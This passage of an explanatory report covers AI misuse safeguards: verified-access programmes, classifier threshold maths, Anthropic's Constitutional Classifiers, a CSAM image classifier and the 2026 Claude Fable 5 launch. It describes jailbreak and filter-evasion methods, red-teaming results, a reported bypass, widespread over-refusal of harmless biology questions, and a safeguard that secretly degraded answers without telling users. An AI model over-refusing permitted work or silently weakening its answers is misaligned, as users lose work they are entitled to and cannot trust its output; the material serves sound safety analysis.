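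The model must also be able to identify which details are dangerous. That may be easy for a bomb recipe, but in biology or computer security only a specialist may recognise the decisive detail. Suppose the scoring model fails to detect it and gives the dangerous answer a safety score of 0.9. If the answer is fully helpful, its reward is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the general explanation in the table above. Training would then teach the model to give the dangerous detail.

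A partial answer usually leaves out the detail that an honest specialist wanted. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 suggested consulting the manufacturer's data and working under a licensed pyrotechnician. That is sensible advice for an amateur, but it is useless to someone who already has the license, and no rewording of the answer can serve both.

### What a check on identity adds

Under verified access, a provider checks who a professional is and then relaxes some safeguards for that person or their employer. In the earlier example, 100 honest testers and 10 thieves asked for attack code, so 9% of them meant harm. Suppose the check approves 80 of the testers and one of the thieves. Only 1 in 81 approved users (about 1.2%) then means harm, so the provider can be much more generous with them. But 20 honest testers still lack verified access, and the approved thief faces fewer safeguards than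 he would have without verification.

OpenAI started its programme for computer security in February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. OpenAI, by contrast, was adding tiers so that more defenders could get its tools. Both companies now run tiered programmes that individuals can join at the lowest level.

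### Verified access for computer security

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models block most security work. Anyone can still use them to review code or patch known problems. Since October 2026, professionals whose work Claude blocks have been able to apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

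| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on a paid plan | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, development of attack code and offensive tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 |

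The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual needs a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie and must describe their security work. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. A company's own testing team that wants Red Team Access must provide proof of its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that its people can do the work, for instance with professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

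Every tier still blocks extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, among other things. Approval does not change the safeguards on biology. It covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to use Claude for its clients.

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and has two tiers. Adults can apply as individuals for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals in work such as analysing malicious software and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for businesses that carry out advanced, authorised security tests, and gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. The newer GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, security capabilities and intended use, and says that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

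On many of the newer models, the normal refusals still apply to approved users unless they turn Daybreak on for the request. Approved users may not resell their access or extend it to customers, and they may only test systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI also published limits in October 2026 that apply whatever reason a user gives.

### Verified access for biology

The biology programmes are narrower and centre on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations that want to use its mainline models for legitimate life-science work. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses include developing vaccines and diagnostics, public-health work and supervised teaching.

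The form also covers insider risks, with questions about channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. An approved organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI has a separate process for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, and OpenAI's *Request access* describes a limited release to eligible institutions.

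Anthropic was slower to open its best models to biologists. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Claude Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development queries, leaving researchers with the less capable Opus models. The company was working with the US government on a programme to let life scientists use its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that vetted organisations can now use that model for both cybersecurity and life-sciences research.

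### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but not who is using it six months later or what an approved employee intends to do with the answers. A stolen account is also more useful to an attacker once the provider has loosened the safeguards on it.

The providers mainly respond by making accounts harder to steal and easier to monitor. Anthropic requires members to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and to replace, at least every seven days, the keys that let software connect to Claude. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will need a phishing-resistant login, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Organisations in the higher tiers must also run background checks and control the devices their staff use. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list.

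These measures work better against thieves than against insiders, who have the right device and login. A background check may catch an insider with a record, but the provider depends on monitoring and on the employer to catch the others. It also relies on the employer's word that each test has the system owner's permission.

Some people will try to disguise who they are. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 who had hidden their location and obscured the purpose of their biology work. Anthropic did not know whether they were trying to make a weapon. The case shows the kind of applicant that a check has to catch, but not that verification failed, since nothing in the report suggests that these users had verified access. Neither company's help pages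 on its cybersecurity programme give figures for misuse by approved users, and outsiders cannot tell how well the checks work without them.

### Researchers without an institution

Checks that rely on institutional backing exclude people who lack it. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one poster complains that researchers in small university labs cannot get enterprise access for administrative or funding reasons, and that many life scientists pay for personal accounts. This is one person's account, but OpenAI's rules support part of it, since its biology form is for organisations only. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, but that program is also open only to select institutions.

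Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI aims to use objective criteria and identity checks to serve "legitimate actors of all sizes" in computer security. Individuals can join Daybreak Blue, but outside an organisation with Red approval, Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra or the later GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models. Independent researchers therefore get relaxed safeguards only on models that OpenAI has since surpassed.

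Anthropic treats individuals better in this respect, because Defense Access includes its Mythos models. Independent researchers still cannot get Red Team Access, which allows attack-code development, but a small testing firm can if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services publicly, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Those are reasonable signs of a real business, though a good tester who works alone would not meet most of them.

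Some organisations may be turned down for reasons they can do little about. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. Rejected applicants can keep using the general models and apply again after seven days, but reapplying so soon is unlikely to help a firm rejected because of its country's laws.

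### The privacy cost

Applicants give up some privacy when they hand over identity documents, and more once they are approved. Anthropic requires data retention by default for members of its programme so that it can look for misuse and identify bad actors. For security professionals, the stored conversations may be more sensitive than the identity documents, because they can describe unfixed flaws that anyone who stole the conversations could exploit.

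Anthropic has responded by exempting some organisations. Those already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping their data, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI treats data retention separately from Daybreak, and approval does not by itself stop it from keeping data. These arrangements suit large customers that negotiate contracts. Independent researchers, who already get the least access, will usually also have to accept having their data stored.

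## How a filter's threshold is set

Most people never apply for verified access, so a filter usually has to classify their requests from the conversation alone. The number it blocks depends on where the provider sets the threshold.

### The trade-off curve

Two rates describe a filter at a given threshold. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Some invented numbers for a single classifier show how they rise together:

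| Flag scores above | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 0.05% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 5% |

A classifier's trade-off curve, which statisticians call an ROC curve, plots its catch rate against its false-positive rate at each threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the filter to another point on the same curve. To catch more harmful requests without flagging more harmless ones, the developer needs a better classifier, which has a higher curve.

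A catch rate alone is not enough to compare two monitors, since one that flagged everything would catch 100%. Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate and compare the monitors' catch rates at that rate. They choose a low rate because no provider would run a filter that blocked, for example, a third of its honest users, even if its catch rate was high.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds in a similar way for Anthropic's filters against chemical weapons. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits on false positives. Under the tightest limit, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

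An earlier prototype, designed mainly to resist attacks, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version with the same rules refused about 1.74% and also stopped more of a sample of recorded attacks. Changing the threshold could not have improved both figures, so the new training must have improved the trade-off between them. The comparison somewhat favors the later version because people wrote those attacks to get past the prototype.

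### The cost rule

To choose a point on the curve, a provider has to weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *C* the cost of blocking a harmless request and *H* the cost of answering a harmful one. If the filter blocks the request, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it lets the request through, the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

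*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*C* + *H*) > *C*, so the filter should block when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

The rule gives very different thresholds for different subjects. In these invented examples, the unit of cost is one harmless joke that the chatbot wrongly refuses to tell:

| Possible harm | *C* | *H* | Block when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rude joke | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
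| A scam letter | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| Help with a biological weapon | 100 | 100 million | about 1 in a million |

A rude joke does so little damage that the filter should block only when a violation is fairly likely. In biology, a wrong refusal does 100 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a joke, because it might delay work on a vaccine. The threshold for biology is still far lower, because a weapon does more harm than a rude joke by a factor much larger than 100.

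The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, but that ratio is hard to estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened. If *H* for the weapon were 10 million instead of 100 million, the threshold would be 1 in 100,000. *H* should include only the harm that the answer adds, which is small for the padlock question.

*C* depends on what the filter does after it flags a request. Passing the request to a less capable model harms an honest user less than refusing it, so a lower threshold makes sense. A ban harms them much more, so the provider should want stronger evidence before imposing one.

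### Who bears each cost

A false positive mostly harms the person whose request the filter blocks. It can also harm others, such as patients who would have benefited from a blocked researcher's work, and the provider, which may lose a customer.

When a filter misses a harmful request, the harm falls mainly on people who had no part in the conversation. Someone who loses her savings to a well-written scam letter may never find out that a chatbot wrote it, and if she isn't a customer, the provider loses no business from her. A provider that counted only its own losses would therefore set *H* too low. Lawsuits and bad publicity can instead lead it to set *H* too high. One disaster that reporters trace to a chatbot could damage the company more than thousands of small refusals, so it may block more than the harm to society would justify.

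### Why most flags can be false

Applying the cost rule requires the probability that a request is harmful, which depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100 million chats and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful chats and 99,999,000 harmless ones.

With the threshold at 0.7, the invented classifier above catches 95% of the harmful chats, which is 950, and misses 50. It also flags 0.05% of the harmless chats, or about 50,000. The precision, which is the share of flagged chats that are really harmful, is

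950 / (950 + 50,000) ≈ 1.9%

The filter wrongly flags only 1 in 2,000 harmless chats, but it still raises about 53 false alarms for each true one. If a worse classifier had to flag 0.38% of harmless chats to catch the same 950 harmful chats, it would raise about 380,000 false alarms, and its precision would be only 0.25%.

The same filter can look excellent in a test where half the chats are harmful, because a 95% catch rate and a 0.05% false-positive rate would then give a precision of over 99.9%. ROOST, which makes free safety software, reports in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI gives a similar warning about precision figures for its own image classifier.

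For the same reason, a score of 0.9 does not usually mean a 90% chance of harm. Suppose half of a classifier's training data was harmful, and a score of 0.9 on such data does mean a 90% chance of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where only 1 chat in 100,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of about 9 to 100,000, a probability of less than 0.01%.

Average precision can also mislead a provider choosing a threshold, because chats that score just above the threshold are less likely to be harmful than those that score higher. If the provider lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, it catches 150 more harmful chats and wrongly flags about 40,000 more harmless ones. Only 0.37% of these extra flags are correct. The scam filter in the cost table should block a chat only if the chance that it is harmful is above 1%, so the threshold should stay at 0.9, even though average precision at 0.7 is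 1.9%.

Lowering the threshold again, from 0.7 to 0.4, would catch 30 more harmful chats but add about 450,000 false alarms, or 15,000 for each additional harmful chat caught. This would still be worthwhile for biological weapons, where the invented ratio treats one missed chat as being as bad as a million false alarms. Anthropic made a similar choice when it blocked a wide margin of mostly harmless biology requests on Claude Fable 5. But when about 98 of every 100 flagged chats are harmless, a single flag is poor grounds for a ban or a police report without further evidence, such as repeated flags.

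### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a family of filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, show how a developer can improve the curve itself. They are named after a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content, which is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's behaviour. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

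Sharma and colleagues had a language model write harmful and harmless conversations that fit the rules. They then translated and reworded the conversations, added known types of jailbreak and trained the classifiers on the results. If the threat changes, Anthropic can revise the rules and generate new training data.

The first generation, published in 2025, checked the user's input with one classifier and the model's output with another. The output classifier scored the reply again after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stopped the reply as soon as the score passed the threshold. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the system blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

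### Reading the whole exchange

Because the two classifiers worked separately, attackers could hide a request from the input classifier and its answer from the output classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attacks that scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text or get the model to reply in disguised language. The output classifier might not flag such a reply, because its meaning is clear only alongside the request.

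The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the request first, then checks the request and reply together as the model writes the reply. To compare the designs, they set each system's thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then had people attack the systems, a kind of testing called red-teaming.

The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against a rebuilt version of the older design, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The rate per attempt fell by about half, though the exchange classifier's rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two discoveries. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read every reply.

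### A cheap first check

To reduce computing time, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not block the user, so the first threshold can be much lower than a threshold for refusal.

The first threshold also has to be low, because any harmful exchange the first classifier misses never reaches the second. The researchers set it low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming.

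The first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger second one, which ran on only about 10% of traffic. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore used as much compute as 33 runs of the larger classifier, and the second stage added 10 more runs. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this arrangement cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, so further savings had to come mainly from there.

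### Probes and the combined score

The final system's first stage is a probe that reads Claude's activations, which a separate classifier normally has no access to. A linear probe multiplies each of these internal numbers by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and the function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

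Training a probe to judge unfinished replies is harder than training it to judge finished ones. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but two exchanges can share a harmless opening before one of them moves on to dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that opening a 50% chance of harm. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the passages where the probe was already most confident of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from stopping a harmless reply.

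In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Each *z* is a score before conversion into a probability, so 0 corresponds to 50% and higher numbers mean a greater chance of harm. If the probe gives 2 (88%) and the classifier gives −3 (5%), the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. The system blocks the reply if the combined score is above its threshold.

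The combination works better than either part because the two tend to be wrong about different attacks. Two separate classifiers agreed more closely, and combining them helped less. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### What the refusal rates measure

Anthropic tested the final system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without affecting users. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The figure for the first generation was 0.38%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change as an 87% drop, but the 0.05% and 0.38% figures measure different things.

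The 0.38% is the amount the classifiers added to the model's own refusal rate in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so chance could have changed the figure noticeably. Those classifiers covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged over a month, under rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

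Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper's figure includes every flagged query, including any that were harmful. The difference is probably small, since the 950 true flags in the base-rate example above are only about 0.001% of all chats. But the filter's precision can't be worked out from this rate unless someone checks the flags.

Cunningham and colleagues also give figures for all the designs that they built:

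| System | Refusals on live traffic | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third between the first generation and the final system, though the final system refused more than the two intermediate versions. The designs guarded different Claude models, so their traffic may have differed, but most of the drop from 0.38% appears to have come before the probe was added.

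The saving in compute is much clearer. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and nearly 30 times less than the rebuilt first-generation design. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show how unevenly refusals are spread across subjects. Suppose that 1 million of the 100 million chats in the earlier example are about chemistry or biology, and that all 50,000 false alarms occur among them. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but scientists and students in those fields have 5% of their chats blocked. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

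### What the red-teaming leaves open

For the final system, Anthropic gave the testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a successful attack. A method counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. No one found a method that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

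This is strong resistance for a filter that refuses so few requests, but finding one serious weakness is not enough to rank the designs reliably. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts should turn up about 3.7 such weaknesses. If attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. The evidence that the final system is stronger than the two-stage version is even weaker.

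The testers may also not represent the most capable attackers. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak (a method that gets detailed answers to most questions on a subject) for the two-stage version. But experts working outside the bounty programme did find some, after substantial effort and with automated tools. The published results for the final system come from the bounty programme.

Red-teaming also cannot measure the catch rate on real traffic. The month of live traffic showed how many queries the system flagged, but nobody knows how many harmful ones it missed. The 95% figure from the first generation's automated tests cannot replace the real rate, because real attackers can abandon methods that fail and repeat those that work.

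A software error can also make a filter fail, even when its classifier is right and whatever its threshold. During red-teaming of the early prototype that refused 44% of traffic, one such error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this error.

### OpenAI's image classifier

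OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), released in November 2026, shows how a better trade-off curve can reduce false alarms without lowering the catch rate. Companies can already recognise known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints. The classifier looks for new ones, including AI-generated images. It gives each image a score to guide human reviewers, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026).

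OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, its precision would be 10%. The new one would flag 520 and still find the 100, so its precision would be 19.2%. Precision would rise by the same factor, about 1.9, whatever the old tool's precision was. OpenAI accordingly describes the flagged images as about twice as likely to contain abuse.

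In the example, reviewers have to open 420 harmless images instead of 900. This saves them time and spares some users from having a stranger look at their private pictures. But the 48% is a relative figure, and reviewers' work would be very different after a doubling from 1% to 2% than after a doubling from 40% to 80%.

Three companies that tested the classifier early reported different measures that are easy to confuse. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is the precision for the highest scores only. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a catch rate. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a share that depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier.

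A single threshold can also protect some children less than others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, examine the figures OpenAI published with the classifier. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If real images resemble the test set, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

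Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with disclosing the gap, since other developers publish no comparable figures and their classifiers may be no better. ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch, says the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. A lower threshold would catch some of the missed images but would also send reviewers more harmless ones from every group. Better training data for the groups the classifier performs worst on could raise their catch rates without sending reviewers more harmless images.

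## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: false alarms, fallbacks and hidden blocks

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters it had deliberately set to catch many harmless requests. It had withheld its previous model of this strength, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic gave only a small group of vetted partners access to Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

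Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 early and accept the false positives rather than wait for more precise filters. It later wrote that refining the filters first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, even for the many users who never ask about biology or hacking.

### Which requests went to the weaker model

The new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead. Anthropic describes this kind of fallback as a far better experience than a refusal, and for most questions it probably was. A student who asked how cells make energy, for example, would still get a good answer.

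In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback to another model was automatic, and the user could see which model had replied. In other companies' software, which reached Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface, the default was to block the request and return a category for the refusal instead of switching models, according to the model's system card. Developers had to turn on the fallback or build their own, so the same question could produce a good answer in one app and an error message in another.

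Falling back to a weaker model protects the public only as far as that model is less dangerous. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with its safeguards performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was producing the answers. An attacker who triggered the filter still got whatever help Opus 4.8 would give.

The biology filter was especially broad and caught most requests about biology and chemistry. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough. In one Anthropic exercise, six teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired an expert in using AI with a biologist, who was a specialist in three teams and a generalist in the other three. Two of the generalist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. Anthropic takes this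 as a sign that the model made up for the missing expertise, though with only six teams the ranking could easily be due to chance.

### How many people the filters affected

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A larger share of users probably encountered a fallback at least once. If each session had an independent 5% chance of triggering one, a person with 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of at least one. Since serious misuse is rare, most of the flagged sessions were probably harmless.

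Fallbacks were much more common in some subjects than in others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, which evaluates AI models, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so people in those fields were in effect paying a higher price for Opus 4.8.

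Some of the blocked questions were very simple. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the release, though the same question received a normal answer within days. Silicon Canals, citing tests by The Verge and Business Insider, reports that questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms also went to Opus 4.8. It adds that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, saw the classifier fire on essentially the first turn of new coding sessions. This made the model nearly unusable for the researcher, a much greater loss than having a question about mitochondria downgraded.

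Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### The safeguard that users could not see

Another safeguard covered requests about developing frontier AI models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large language models. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards.

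At launch, Fable 5 still answered these requests instead of falling back to Opus 4.8, but the safeguard made its answers less effective without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog, but only in one passage of its 319 pages. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Some critics objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called it "appalling" that Anthropic could reduce his access without telling him. He was more tolerant of the visible filters on biology and cybersecurity, calling them frustrating but "intellectually consistent" in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would increase its lead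 by continuing to use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, an objection that applies equally to open refusals.

Late on 10 June, Anthropic said it would keep the restriction but make it visible, with flagged requests falling back to Opus 4.8. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, and that this takes time. It could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

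### What a notice is worth to an honest user and to an evader

Anthropic's original reasoning has some force. If an evader keeps rewording a blocked request and each version has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, he needs about 20 attempts on average. He knows at once when one has worked if the system announces every block, but if it hides them, he has 20 plausible answers, of which perhaps one is at full strength, and must work out which. In AI development, that could mean running code for hours. He also learns less about where the limit lies, so the provider has less need for a wide margin around it.

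However, secrecy works least well against large AI companies, the rivals that Anthropic had most reason to fear. They can afford to test the answers, or to send the same question to several models and compare the results, while a doctoral student usually lacks the money and time to do so. Large companies would also know to check, because the system card had disclosed the safeguard.

An honest user who sees a notice can switch to another model or report the mistake. Without a notice, she may trust a deliberately weakened answer and spend days training a model that won't work well. Understanding AI reports that critics also worried academics would be unable to measure Fable 5's abilities properly. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not give a watered-down answer without saying so, but the hidden safeguard was designed to do that.

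The secrecy could also make people suspicious of answers that the safeguard had never touched. Suppose that, of 10,000 answers from Fable 5, 3 are poor because the safeguard weakened them and another 200 are poor because of ordinary mistakes. None of the 203 people who receive a poor answer can tell whether Anthropic intended it.

Visible blocks also help the provider find its mistakes. People could post their downgraded questions about proteins and mitochondria because they saw the switch. A researcher who got a worse answer without notice would have had nothing definite to report, and outsiders could do little to check Anthropic's claim of very few false positives.

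Making the blocks visible meant using a broader filter. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but it did not estimate how many. Even if the visible filter caught five times as many harmless requests, the change would reduce the total harm to honest users if a secretly weakened answer was more than five times as bad for them as a switch to Opus 4.8. That seems likely for someone about to start an expensive training run, but not for someone with a casual question.

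### The export controls and the Amazon report

The US government became concerned that the filters were too weak, even as users complained that they blocked too much. On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, PBS reported. The government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day.

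Martin reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026) that the order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals on national security grounds. It applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

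If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Had the request been blocked, it would have gone to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws unless its own safeguards intervened. But Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its models back into service, and its comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report, not what a more skilled attacker could have obtained with the same method.

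The safeguards had looked strong in tests before the release. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Another tester sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. These results are compatible with Amazon's, since a method that fails on most dangerous tasks can still get past the filter on a few.

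### When a bypass counts as a failure

Anthropic called the Amazon case borderline because, by its account, the bypass reached only routine defensive work within the filter's safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. A wide margin means that a small breach can occur without exposing anything dangerous. But it also makes breaches easier to demonstrate, because anyone who gets a harmless answer that the filter was supposed to block can truthfully report having beaten it. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

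Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company was already in conflict with the administration because Anthropic had refused to lift limits on using Claude for mass surveillance, but it did not openly accuse the White House of retaliation.

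Neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
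- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can obtain the technique.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models holds, the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain. A government that looked only at whether the filter had failed would treat this bypass the same as a much more dangerous one.

### What the 99% figure covers

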